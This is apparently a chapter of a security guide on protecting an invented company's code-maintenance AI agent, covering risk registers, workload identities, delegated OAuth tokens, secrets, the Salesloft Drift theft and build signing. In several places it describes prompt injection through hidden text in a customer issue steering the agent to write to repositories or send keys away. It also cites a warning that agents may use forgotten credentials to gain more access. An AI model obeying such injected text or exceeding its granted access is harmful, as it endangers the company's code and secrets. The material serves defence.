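The register has seven columns. These are the rows for the two assets graded above.

| Asset | Location | Owner | Objective | Grade | Test | Next review |
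|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Settings file on the company cluster | Head of developer tools | Only the release service and cluster administrators can change it; runs start only with a version that two engineers approved; alert within five minutes of any other change | C LOW, I HIGH, A LOW | On a test copy, edit as a developer, then as an administrator; try to start a run; time the alert | 15 January 2027 |
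| Log store | Storage on the company cluster, plus backups | Head of security operations | Only security engineers with an open incident can read records, for eight hours per request; nobody can alter or delete a record for 90 days; searches work again within four hours of an outage | C HIGH, I MODERATE, A MODERATE | Read as a developer, then with an expired request; try to delete a test record as an administrator; time a recovery | 15 January 2027 |

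The location entry has to cover every copy, since a backup of the logs is as sensitive as the original. The example gives job titles, but a real register would name people. The inventory's list of dependencies stays in a separate table, which the company can match to the register by asset.

A review checks whether the objective and grade are still right, whereas a test checks whether the deployment meets them. Some events should trigger a review before the date in the last column. For example, if the company let the agent merge its own pull requests, the owner of the system prompt would have to reconsider the prompt's availability grade and the time limit for the alert.

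### When objectives conflict

An owner can't always meet every objective in full. Suppose the tool servers' credentials expire after 60 minutes, and each server renews its credential after 30. An administrator revokes access by setting the vault to refuse the next renewal, so a stolen credential can keep working for up to 60 minutes. But every server has at least 30 minutes left on its credential, so a vault outage shorter than that does no harm.

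If the company cuts the credential lifetime to 10 minutes and renews after five, a thief can use a stolen credential for at most 10 minutes, but a vault outage of just over five minutes can stop some of the tool servers. In this design, faster revocation always means less tolerance for outages. The gateway could instead check a list of revoked credentials at every call, which would cut off access within seconds. But then someone has to decide whether the gateway should refuse or allow calls when it can't reach the list.

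Comparing the grades is often enough to settle such questions. The code-maintenance agent's availability is graded LOW, and misuse of its repository access could do serious damage, so the company chooses 10 minutes and accepts some stoppages. A hospital whose staff relied on an agent to find patients' records might choose differently. If both objectives are HIGH, somebody has to judge which matters more. When the conflict involves two assets with different owners, such as the vault and the agent, that person should have authority over both.

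Logs create a similar conflict, because detailed records improve accountability but expose more information if they are stolen. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends tamper-evident records with personal information redacted where necessary. Redaction eases the conflict but doesn't remove it, since an investigator may later need the redacted text.

Emergencies are another common case, since an engineer may need access at night that the normal rules forbid. Rajagopalan and Rao allow no overrides in their policy language, because their proofs require each added policy only to narrow what is permitted. Administrators instead create a temporary group with an expiry time. This limits how long the exception lasts, but the company must still decide who may create such a group and for what reasons.

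Common Criteria states that owners should be able to defend the risks they accept. They can only do so later if they wrote down their reasons. The record can be short. In a FIPS 199 example, the managers of a power plant calculate a LOW confidentiality grade for their control system, then raise it to MODERATE because disclosure of system-level information could do more harm than the calculated grade implies.

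For the credential lifetime, the head of developer tools could attach this note to the register:

*Credentials last 10 minutes. We accept that the agent may stop if the vault is down for more than five minutes, because engineers can fix bugs by hand. Decided on 7 October 2026. Reconsider if the agent starts to handle urgent repairs at night.*

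## Workload identities and delegated authority

When the gateway receives a request to open a pull request, it needs to know which program sent the request and for whom. A workload identity answers the first question. Delegated authority, the permission that an agent uses on behalf of a person or another agent, depends on the answer to the second. The company sets one objective for both:

*The gateway can distinguish the agent from every other program and every person. Only the intended program can obtain the agent's identity. The agent never has more authority than someone delegated to it. Ten minutes after an administrator revokes the identity or the delegation, no service accepts it.*

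### How SPIFFE and SPIRE issue an identity

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard under which the system a program runs in confirms the program's identity. The program then doesn't need a password to prove who it is, which matters because delivering a password safely also requires identifying the program. SPIRE is software that implements SPIFFE. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

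The invented company runs a SPIRE server on its cluster and a small helper program on each machine. SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", although it contains no language model. An identity goes through five steps:

1. Registration entry: an administrator records a name for the program, the machines it may run on and the attributes it must have, such as its service account (a Kubernetes identity) and the digest of its container image.
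2. Attestation of the machine: the helper sends the server evidence of which machine it is on, for example a document signed by the cloud provider. The server checks the evidence and gives the helper its own credential.
3. Attestation of the program: the harness asks the helper for an identity and presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and asks Kubernetes which container that process belongs to. It then looks for an entry whose attributes all match.
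4. Issue: the harness receives a private key and a certificate, signed by the server, that contains the program's name. Certificates last an hour by default, and the company has cut this to 10 minutes.
5. Renewal: about halfway through the certificate's life, the helper gets a new one and passes it to the harness. If an administrator deletes the entry, renewals stop, but the last certificate works until it expires.

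When the harness connects to the gateway, each side proves that it has the private key for its certificate, so a copied certificate is useless without the key.

The attributes in the entry determine how easily an intruder can get the identity. If the entry specifies only the service account, anyone who can start a program under that account can get it. Adding the image digest keeps out other images, but someone then has to update the entry at every release, or the new version can't reach the gateway. Even with the digest, a person who opens a shell inside the agent's container can usually get the identity, because the container still matches the entry.

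Attestation doesn't detect prompt injection either. An agent that has read an issue containing malicious instructions is still the program the company registered, so its credentials continue to renew.

SPIRE also adds assets to the inventory.

| Asset | What someone who controls it could do |
|---|---|
| Trust root, the key behind every certificate | Create a valid identity for any program, with no entry or attestation |
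| Identity server | Issue identities, or stop all renewals |
| Registration entries | Give the agent's name to a different program |
| Helper on each machine | Take the identity of every program assigned to that machine |

The trust root is the most dangerous of these to lose. In an attack that NIST cites in its guidance on protecting tokens, foreign actors stole a commercial signing key, forged tokens with it and entered government email accounts. They took more than 60,000 emails from one agency, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). The theft of the signing key defeated the objective that only the identity provider can issue tokens. An agency that audited only its own list of accounts would probably have found nothing wrong.

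### Service accounts and cloud federation

Kubernetes gives programs identities called service accounts. It can issue a program a short-lived signed token that names the account and the token's intended recipient. Cloud identity federation lets programs use these identities outside the cluster. An administrator configures the cloud provider to trust the cluster's tokens and links a service account to a cloud role, which is a set of permissions. The program then exchanges its token for a short-lived cloud credential, so nobody has to store a permanent cloud key.

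| | Service account | Cloud federation | SPIFFE/SPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the identity | Any program that runs under the account | Any program with a token for the linked account | A program that matches an entry |
| Usual credential | A token that works for whoever holds it | A short-lived cloud credential | A certificate and private key |
| Where it works | The cluster, and services that trust its tokens | One cloud provider's services | Any service that trusts the company's root |
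| What else needs protection | The right to start programs or issue tokens under the account | The link between account and role | The four assets above |

Podala Narasimha gives each agent and each class of tool server its own service account and never uses the default one. Programs that don't call Kubernetes, especially sandboxes for generated code, get no token. He uses federation for cloud access and suggests SPIRE for identities that must work across clusters.

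Service accounts would probably be enough for a company with one cluster, since SPIRE adds a server that can fail or be compromised. The example company accepts that risk because it wants the gateway to require a private key. Federation is risky too, because a carelessly configured link can trust every account in the cluster instead of one, which gives every program the cloud role.

### Acting for an engineer

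The agent's certificate doesn't show which engineer assigned the issue. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access, has an extension called token exchange that can provide this information.

The gateway sends the engineer's token and proof of the agent's identity to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens. That server checks both and returns a new token with fewer permissions. The new token's `sub` (subject) field names the engineer, and its `act` (actor) field names the agent. In Podala Narasimha's design, the tool server reads both fields and allows only actions that both the engineer and the agent are permitted to take. AWS offers a similar function that lets services check the user's permissions without the agent ever holding the user's credentials.

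The standard defines the two fields but leaves the permissions to the authorization server's policy. A badly configured server could identify both parties correctly and still grant the agent all of the engineer's permissions. It could also omit the actor field, in which case the tool server couldn't distinguish the agent from the engineer.

If the agent passes work to a sub-agent, the actor field can also contain the earlier actors. Under the standard, only the subject and the current actor count in access decisions, and the earlier actors are listed for information. Somebody therefore has to make sure that each exchange narrows the permissions. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to NIST, correctly argues that OAuth and SPIFFE don't fully cover such chains. It recommends verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a recipient can check without contacting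 the issuer. SpruceID sells software for these credentials.

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it. A proof-of-possession token works only together with a private key. In Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension, the program requesting a token creates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the program signs a short message that contains the time, the web address and the type of request. The receiving service checks that the signature comes from the key pair identified by the fingerprint, so someone who finds the token in a log can't use it.

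DPoP doesn't protect against an agent hijacked by prompt injection, because that agent still has the key. The program may also have a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, calls a refresh token kept beside a short-lived token "a long-lived secret by another name" in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026).

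### The confused deputy

Suppose an engineer may write to 12 repositories, the agent may write to 5, and 3 are on both lists. How the company combines these permissions determines which repositories a run can change.

| Design | Repositories the run can write to | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the engineer's login | 12 | Nobody approved the agent for 9 of them, and the logs show only the engineer |
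| The agent uses only its own identity | 5 | The engineer has no right to change 2 of them |
| The agent has both credentials and can use either | 12 + 5 − 3 = 14 | Both problems occur |
| The tool server requires both permissions | 3 | The issue concerns only 1 of them |
| The token is also limited to the issue's repository | 1 | A fix that spans repositories needs another token |

A confused deputy is a program that mistakenly uses its own authority for a requester who lacks it. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory. A user who couldn't write directly to the billing file in that directory named it as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

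In the second design, the agent becomes a confused deputy if the engineer asks it to change one of the two repositories that only the agent can write to. The engineer may not know that they lack write access. Requiring both the engineer and the agent to have write access prevents this.

It doesn't prevent prompt injection, though. Hidden text in a customer's issue could still make the agent write to three repositories, or to one if the token is limited to the task. The token names the engineer who assigned the issue, but the tool server can't use it to determine who wrote the instruction the model followed. The company should therefore choose the last design and allow the run only to open a pull request in that one repository.

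These limits also depend on the tool server. The repository receives only the tool server's token, which has to cover all five of the agent's repositories. A bug in the tool server's check can therefore let a run that should reach one repository reach all five. Thakker warns about a similar arrangement, in which a proxy attaches credentials to any request the agent makes. He recommends that such a proxy have a separate identity for each agent and a list of permitted destinations.

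Some agents work for no particular person. Thakker's example is an agent that sorts support tickets from all customers. It runs under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only labels and routing. When an agent does a task for one person, Thakker wants each request to carry both the agent's identity and that person's, as the code-maintenance agent's requests do.

### NIST's work and the main objection to it

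The concept paper by Booth and colleagues consists mostly of questions, including how to revoke an agent's keys, how to handle delegation, and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The planned project covers agents inside an enterprise and initially excludes external agents from untrusted sources.

*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from NIST's cybersecurity center (NCCoE), announces that a summary of the comments has been published. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said at a conference that about 650 responses had arrived by email. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, he described a community divided over whether to extend or replace existing standards, with more people in favor of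 extending them.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Galluzzo, draws on the comments to describe bad habits in early deployments. People share their passwords with agents, so nobody can tell afterwards which of them did what. They also run agents on laptops under local user accounts, as in the table's first design, so the agent can do whatever the user can. The post suggests running such agents in a tightly controlled container. It describes long-lived keys and overly broad permissions as old problems that agents make worse.

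The post also warns about approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests click "allow" without reading them. If each of the example's 40 runs asked for approval twice an hour, one approver would receive 80 requests an hour. A token that already limits the run to one repository makes many of those requests unnecessary.

Several readers objected in the comments that a valid identity doesn't show that an action is authorized. One pointed out that an agent can switch tools or delegate after it starts, so its work may no longer match what anyone asked for even though every identity and individual permission is valid. Some of these commenters were promoting their own products, but the customer's hostile issue shows that they are right.

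Better tokens would help with part of this. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that the post mentions, let a program ask for a specific action instead of a broad category of access. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has related work under way:

- Transaction Tokens carry the user's identity and the purpose of a request through a chain of services.
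- Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) deals with programs that have to identify themselves across different systems.
- The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets a program use an employee's company sign-in to obtain access to another application.

A service could use a Transaction Token for one issue to refuse a write to an unrelated repository. It would still accept a harmful pull request to the right repository, so the company also needs a tool policy and human reviewers.

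NIST went further in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the ten tenets separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. Stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet, so a company can't satisfy them just by buying a product that supports OAuth.

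### Auditing identities and delegations

The auditor first exports every registration entry, service account, cloud role link and OAuth client, and compares them with the inventory of agents. An agent with no identity of its own is probably using someone else's, while an identity with no running agent may belong to one the company has retired. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* lists these orphaned identities among the risks identified by the Kantara Initiative, an industry group. Another is "identity drift", in which an agent gains capabilities without a review of its authorization. To find drift, the auditor can look for agents whose tools have changed since someone last approved their permissions.

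The auditor finds shared identities by searching the gateway's log for one name used by different images or from unexpected machines. All 40 runs of the code-maintenance agent legitimately share a name, so each call also needs a run identifier. SpruceID recommends a lasting identity for the agent and separate, temporary permissions for each task. This arrangement also lets an administrator stop one run without stopping the others.

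The auditor next compares the permissions granted to the agent with those it has used. Suppose the agent has permission to write to five repositories but wrote to only four in the past 90 days. The owner should either explain why the agent needs write access to the fifth or remove that permission. Lack of use doesn't prove that a permission is unnecessary, since the agent may need it only for a yearly release. A permission in regular use may also be too broad, for example if the agent can delete branches in a repository where it only opens pull requests.

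The auditor then has programs that should not receive the agent's identity request it, on a test copy whose entry specifies the machine, service account and image digest.

| Program that asks | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Intended image, account and machine | Receives the identity |
| Intended image under another account | Refused |
| Another image under the agent's account | Refused |
| Intended image on a machine outside the entry | Refused |
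| Another program inside the agent's container | Probably receives the identity |

The first attempt is needed because a broken identity server would refuse every program and so appear to pass the other tests. If the last program receives the identity, the deployment fails the objective that only the intended program can obtain it. The company then has to either make the entry stricter, for example by adding a fingerprint of the program file, or write the exception into the objective and restrict who can open a shell in the container.

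Finally, the auditor revokes a test identity and times how long it keeps working. Certificates last 10 minutes and the helper renews them after five, so a test started at a random moment could measure anything from five to 10 minutes. To measure the worst case, the auditor should delete the identity's entry immediately after a renewal, then every few seconds call each service that accepts the identity, until all of them refuse it.

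The test should include a connection that was already open when the auditor deleted the entry. Many services check a certificate only when a connection begins, so an agent that stays connected could keep working for hours. The company can make the gateway close each connection when its certificate expires, or check the name again at every call.

Delegations need their own test, because disabling an engineer's account may not invalidate tokens the authorization server has already issued. The auditor disables a test engineer's account mid-run and measures how long afterward the run's last successful call occurs. If the gateway can still exchange that engineer's old token for new ones, the run could continue well past the 10-minute limit.

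### The register rows

In the grades, Auth, Acc and Rev stand for authenticity, accountability and revocability. The identity server has a higher availability grade (MODERATE) than the agent's own identity because other company programs also depend on the server.

| Asset | Location | Owner | Objective | Grade | Test | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's workload identity | Harness memory and the helpers on the cluster's machines | Head of developer tools | Only the registered agent can obtain it; every service refuses it within 10 minutes of revocation | C HIGH, I HIGH, A LOW, Auth HIGH, Rev HIGH | Request it from the wrong programs; revoke it just after renewal and time the last accepted call | 15 January 2027 |
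| Delegated tokens | Gateway and repository tool server | Repository administrator | Each names the engineer and the agent, and permits only pull requests to the issue's repository; no service accepts it 10 minutes after revocation | C HIGH, I HIGH, A LOW, Acc HIGH, Rev HIGH | Try a repository that only one party may change; use a copied token without its key; disable a test engineer during a run | 15 January 2027 |
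| Registration entries and cloud role links | Identity server's database and cloud account | Head of platform engineering | Every entry and link has an owner; changes need two engineers' approval | C LOW, I HIGH, A MODERATE | Compare them with the inventory; try to change one with a single approval | 15 January 2027 |
| Identity server and helpers | Company cluster | Head of platform engineering | Only platform administrators can change them; renewals resume within four minutes of an outage | C HIGH, I HIGH, A MODERATE | Try a change as a developer; stop the test server and time its recovery | 15 January 2027 |
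| Trust root | Key store used by the identity server | Head of security operations | Only the identity server can sign with it; nobody can export it; every service can switch to a new root within one day | C HIGH, I HIGH, A MODERATE, Rev HIGH | Try to sign and export as an administrator; replace the root on a test copy and time the switch | 15 January 2027 |

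## Secrets

Workload identities replace some passwords, but many outside services still accept only a secret, which is a value that gives access to whoever holds it. The invented company's model provider, for example, accepts any request that carries the company's API key. The deployment depends on at least five secrets.

| Secret | Who uses it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's API key | Harness | Run up the company's bill and perhaps read data stored in its account |
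| Repository token | Repository tool server | Read private code and open pull requests in five repositories |
| Refresh token | Supplier's agent in the issue tracker | Keep getting new access tokens for the company's issues |
| Metrics database password | Metrics tool server | Read the cluster's usage data |
| Webhook secret | Issue tracker and the service that starts runs | Start a run by forging a notice that an engineer assigned an issue |

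A webhook is an automatic message that one service sends another when something happens, and the sender signs it with a secret that both services share. Software signing keys are secrets too, but the register lists them with the software they sign.

The company sets one objective for all five:

*Only the intended programs can read the secret. It permits no more than its job requires and expires as early as the job allows. The company knows where every copy is, and staff have practised replacing it.*

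"As early as the job allows" is too vague to test, so the register gives a time for each secret.

### Where copies collect

| Place | How a secret gets there |
|---|---|
| Configuration file | A developer follows a setup guide that puts the key in the MCP settings, then commits the file |
| Environment variable | An operator sets it for the agent, and the programs that the agent starts inherit it |
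| Prompt | A customer pastes a key into an issue, or a user types a password because the agent asked for it |
| Agent memory | The agent saves notes on a conversation that contained a key |
| Tool output | A script prints its settings to help with debugging |
| Container layer | One build step copies in a key file and a later step deletes it, but the earlier layer still contains it |
| Backup | Backup software uploads a laptop's settings files to cloud storage |

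*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes the backup route and also lists application logs and files that every user of a shared machine can read.

Secrets in tool output are easy to overlook because printing a value was fairly harmless when only the developer saw it. In an agent's run, the printed text becomes part of the conversation, which the harness resends with every request. If a script prints an access token near the start of a run with 200 model requests, the provider may receive it almost 200 times, and the harness's log may keep it too.

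Ordinary machines can also hold many copies of the same secret. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyzes data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in which malicious software packages collected secrets from the machines that installed them. On average, each secret that still worked was in about eight places on the same machine. Most of the 6,943 machines were build servers, so searching only developers' laptops would have missed them. Deleting one copy does little good in such cases, and the company has to replace the secret.

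### How much leaks

GitGuardian scans public GitHub commits for secrets. It recognizes many keys by their format and uses machine learning to find passwords and other secrets that have no fixed format. In 2025 it counted 28.65 million new secrets, 34 percent more than the year before. But the number of commits grew by 43 percent, so the number of new secrets per commit fell by about 6 percent.

GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, and 2,117 of them (8.8 percent) worked when tested. The rest probably include secrets that no longer worked and secrets it could not test.

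GitGuardian sells secret scanners, so it benefits from alarming numbers. Some of the comparisons in its report can also mislead. GitGuardian found secrets in 32.2 percent of internal repositories and 5.6 percent of public ones, but the internal ones presumably belong to its customers, who may have bought a scanner because they already had a problem. Commits written with Claude Code contained secrets about twice as often as the average public commit in 2025, though the gap had closed by December.

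The best academic measurement is in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular tasks. The researchers took a random sample of 17,022 skills from one marketplace and narrowed it to 3,156 candidates by analyzing the text and code. They ran each candidate in a sandbox with fake credentials, each marked so that they could trace a leak to its source. After reviewing the suspicious cases by hand, they confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1 percent of the sample. They judged 83 of these malicious and 437 careless. Of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills, 1,007 involved exposing credentials in output, such as by printing them.

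*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) reports leakage risks in 1,317 of 10,655 MCP servers, or 12.4 percent. A risk here is a path by which private data of any kind could reach an output such as a log. A possible path is weaker evidence than a leak observed in a sandbox, and much of the data may not be credentials. The three sources count secrets, skills and servers, so none gives the probability that a particular company's deployment leaks.

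### Environment, vault or broker

The simplest design puts the secret in the agent's environment variables. An operator enters the API key as a setting, Kubernetes passes it to the container when a run starts, and the harness adds it to each request. Other programs in the run can usually read it too, including the tests of the code that the agent is fixing. An agent that follows hidden instructions could send the key to an outsider, who could use it from anywhere until the company replaced it. GitGuardian recommends using a secrets manager to fill the environment variables, which keeps the key out of the settings file, but the agent can read it just as easily.

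With a vault, the harness fetches the secret at run time. It proves its workload identity, and the vault checks which secrets that identity may read, records the request and returns the secret. For some services, the vault can create a new short-lived credential each time. It can also require hardware attestation first, which Forough and colleagues describe as a way to decide whether to release a secret. But a manipulated agent still passes the identity and attestation checks, and if it can run commands in the harness's container, it can probably fetch the secret and send it away. The vault still helps the company because stolen copies expire and an administrator has one place to stop new ones from being issued.

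A broker keeps the secret away from the agent. The harness sends a request without a key. The broker checks the caller's identity, the destination and the requested action, then gets the key from the vault, attaches it and forwards the request. Before returning the reply, the broker should check that it doesn't contain the key, because some error messages repeat it. The example's repository tool server already works this way, so the repository token never reaches the harness.

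| | Environment | Vault | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a manipulated agent read the secret? | Yes | Yes, if its identity may fetch it | Only if a reply or a bug reveals it |
| How long could an outsider use a stolen copy? | Until the company replaces it | Until it expires or someone revokes it | The agent has no copy to pass on |
| Can the agent misuse the access during the run? | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the broker's rules |

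A manipulated agent behind a broker can still use up the model budget or open a harmful pull request. The broker also becomes a more valuable target because it can use every secret it attaches. GitGuardian found such a weakness at Smithery, which hosts MCP servers. A bug in Smithery's build process exposed a token whose excessive permissions gave access to more than 3,000 hosted servers and the API keys of thousands of customers.

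The invented company decides the broker is worth this risk. It moves the provider's API key from the harness to the gateway, and model requests now pass through the gateway, like tool calls.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

A supplier that holds its customers' tokens is in much the same position as a broker. Many companies that put Drift, an AI chatbot, on their websites also connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Each connection gave Drift OAuth tokens, so its owner, Salesloft, held delegated access to the data of hundreds of companies.

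Intruders were in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. In September, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to at least 8–18 August. The thieves had valid tokens, so they didn't need a flaw in Salesforce itself. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August. Salesloft asked customers that day to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but its notice didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025).

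One of the customers, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), learned on 23 August that the theft affected it. By then the thieves had copied the text of its support cases. Larsen and colleagues assessed that the thieves were mainly looking for more credentials. Cloudflare found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text, where its own customers had presumably pasted them while asking for help. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

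The stolen assets were the delegated tokens, and Salesloft failed to meet the objective that only Drift could read them. Cloudflare couldn't have tested from outside whether Salesloft met that objective, but it could have limited what the tokens allowed and watched for large exports. In a separate failure, neither Cloudflare nor its customers had kept track of the 104 tokens copied into Cloudflare's support cases.

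Afterwards Cloudflare disconnected every outside product from Salesforce, issued new secrets and began replacing them weekly. Weekly replacement limits how long a forgotten copy of a secret works, but the thieves finished the export less than five days after entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, so the whole theft could have happened between two replacements.

### A year or an hour

Suppose the company replaces a key valid for 365 days with a token valid for one hour. The key lasts 365 × 24 = 8,760 times as long, but the risk doesn't fall by that factor, because the reduction also depends on what a thief has.

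| Situation | 365-day key | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| The thief finds a month-old backup | May work for up to 335 more days | Has expired |
| The thief takes a fresh copy, and the company revokes it after 24 hours | Works for 24 hours | Works for at most one hour |
| The thief takes a fresh copy and exports the data at once | Works | Works |
| The thief controls the program that renews the credential | Works until the company removes the thief | Renewals continue until the company removes the thief |

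A short lifetime makes old copies of a token useless but does little against a thief who uses one immediately. The main export from Cloudflare took three minutes and 22 seconds. The example company's 10-minute tokens always have at least five minutes left, so a stolen one would last long enough for such an export.

One-hour tokens could still have hindered the thieves at Cloudflare, who spent days exploring before they copied the support cases. They would have had to finish before the token expired or keep stealing new ones, unless they also had a refresh token. A token's permissions matter as well as its lifetime, because a thief could do more harm with an hour of write access to every repository than with a year of read access to the cluster metrics.

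### Auditing secrets

The auditor scans the current files in each repository, then the full commit history, because deleting a key from a file leaves it in earlier versions. The scan should also cover every layer of each container image, the log store, saved prompts, agent memory, and tickets and chat. In GitGuardian's data, 28 percent of incidents involved secrets that appeared only in places such as chat and tickets.

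The auditor checks whether each secret found still works. With the owner's permission, a program can send the issuing service a harmless request, such as asking which account a token belongs to. The result is live, dead or unknown, and the company should treat unknown secrets as live until someone shows otherwise. GitGuardian calculates that teams that fix only confirmed live secrets miss 46 percent of the critical ones. That figure relies on GitGuardian's own risk score, which is part of what it sells, but many internal passwords do lack a public service to test them against.

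The auditor then looks for each secret's owner in the vault's records, the issuer's account pages and the commit history. The audit's list should contain a keyed fingerprint of each secret instead of the secret itself, so that the audit doesn't create another copy.

#### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential gives no access, but any attempt to use it triggers an alert. The company puts a different decoy in each place it wants to watch, so the alert shows where the thief found it. Thieves do test the credentials they find. On 9 August 2025, for example, the Drift thieves used TruffleHog, an open-source secret scanner, to check whether a Cloudflare API token worked. A decoy in the support cases might therefore have revealed the theft.

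The company's own agent may also trigger the alert. NIST warns that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. An unused decoy is weak evidence that nobody has stolen it, because a thief may have recognized it as a decoy or not tested it yet.

#### Rehearsing replacement

In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64 percent still worked. It thinks many companies leave leaked keys in place because they fear that replacing them will break something. A rehearsal shows what would break:

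1. Create a new key while the old one still works.
2. Put the new key in the vault and wait for every known program to switch.
3. Look for any further use of the old key, which would reveal a copy that the company didn't know about.
4. Revoke the old key and confirm that the service refuses it.
5. Record how long this took and what stopped working.

After a theft, the company may have to revoke the old key first and accept an outage, so staff should practise that order too.

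#### What scanners miss

Scanners are best at finding keys with a recognizable format. They are worse at finding ordinary passwords, and can miss secrets that have been encoded or split. They may also miss a leak that happens only when the program runs. Chen and colleagues found that 76.3 percent of the leaking skills could be identified only by analyzing both the written instructions and the code. Their code analysis could also lose track of a secret once the program copied it to another variable.

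The auditor can estimate how many secrets a scanner misses by planting fake ones of different kinds in a test repository, for example 20. If the scanner finds only 14, a clean result elsewhere is weak evidence that no secrets are there. The auditor can also run a test copy of the agent with marked fake keys and search its prompts and logs for the marks, which would catch some of the leaks that occur only at run time. Neither test covers copies of secrets on a supplier's systems or shows who has already read a secret.

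### The register rows

The provider's key has a HIGH integrity grade because someone who replaced it with a key from their own account might be able to read the company's prompts in that account.

| Asset | Location | Owner | Objective | Grade | Test | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's API key | Vault and gateway | Head of developer tools | Only the gateway can read it; it permits only model requests, up to a daily spending limit; staff replace it every 30 days, or within one hour of a suspected theft | C HIGH, I HIGH, A LOW, Rev HIGH | Search a test run's environment, prompts and logs for a marked key; rehearse replacement | 15 January 2027 |
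| Repository token | Vault and repository tool server | Repository administrator | Only that tool server can read it; it can't change the main branch; it expires after 10 minutes and stops working within five minutes of a revocation request | C HIGH, I HIGH, A LOW, Rev HIGH | Request it as the harness; try to write to a test repository's main branch; revoke it and time the last accepted call | 15 January 2027 |
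| Supplier's refresh token | Supplier's cloud | Issue-tracker administrator | It permits only reading issues; the company can revoke it within 15 minutes without the supplier's help; a bulk export raises an alert | C HIGH, I MODERATE, A LOW, Rev HIGH | Try a write through a test connection; export test issues; revoke the connection | 15 January 2027 |
| Metrics database password | Vault and metrics tool server | Head of platform engineering | Only that tool server can read it; it permits only reading metrics; staff replace it every 30 days | C LOW, I LOW, A LOW | Try to change a test record; rehearse replacement | 15 January 2027 |
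| Webhook secret | Issue tracker, vault and the service that starts runs | Head of developer tools | Only those three can read it; a notice signed with a replaced secret never starts a run | C MODERATE, I MODERATE, A LOW, Auth MODERATE | Replace it on a test copy, then send a notice signed with the old one | 15 January 2027 |
| Secrets vault | Company cluster, plus backups | Head of security operations | Each program can read only its own secrets; changes to access rules need two engineers' approval; service resumes within four minutes of an outage | C HIGH, I HIGH, A MODERATE, Acc HIGH | Request another program's secret; try a rule change with one approval; time a recovery | 15 January 2027 |
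| Scan results and list of decoys | Security team's restricted storage | Head of security operations | Only the security team can read them; they contain no usable secret | C HIGH, I MODERATE, A LOW | Read them as a developer; scan them for live secrets | 15 January 2027 |

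## Signing keys, build artifacts and registries

Suppose a developer fixes a bug in the harness and the company releases version 2.8. The release goes through six steps, each with an asset to protect.

| Step | Asset | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch outside packages | Lock file, the list of packages the build may use | The build uses only packages that match the reviewed list |
| Build the image | Release job in the build pipeline | No other job can change its files or read its credentials |
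| Write the provenance | Signed record of how and from what source the job built the image | The build service writes the record, and the build's own steps can't alter it |
| Sign the image | Signing key | Only the release job can use it, and every use leaves a record |
| Publish the image | Company registry | Only the release job can add an image, and nobody can replace one |
| Check the image at deployment | The cluster's list of approved images and trusted signers | The cluster starts only images that the release job signed and the build engineer approved |

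A failure at an early step can pass through all the later ones. If a malicious package gets into the build, the release job will sign and publish the resulting image, and the cluster will start it.

### Hashes, digests and tags

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 fingerprint as a given one.

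A container image consists of layers of files. Its digest is the hash of a manifest, a small file that lists the hash of each layer. If someone changes one byte in a layer, that layer's hash changes, so the manifest and the image's digest change too.

A tag such as "2.8" is a label in the registry, and anyone with the right permission can move it to another image. A run that starts on Tuesday may then use different code from one that started on Monday, although both are labeled 2.8. Even two runs that start together can differ, because a machine that already has a copy of "2.8" may reuse it. If the operator specifies the image's digest instead, the cluster either gets the exact image that matches the digest or returns an error.

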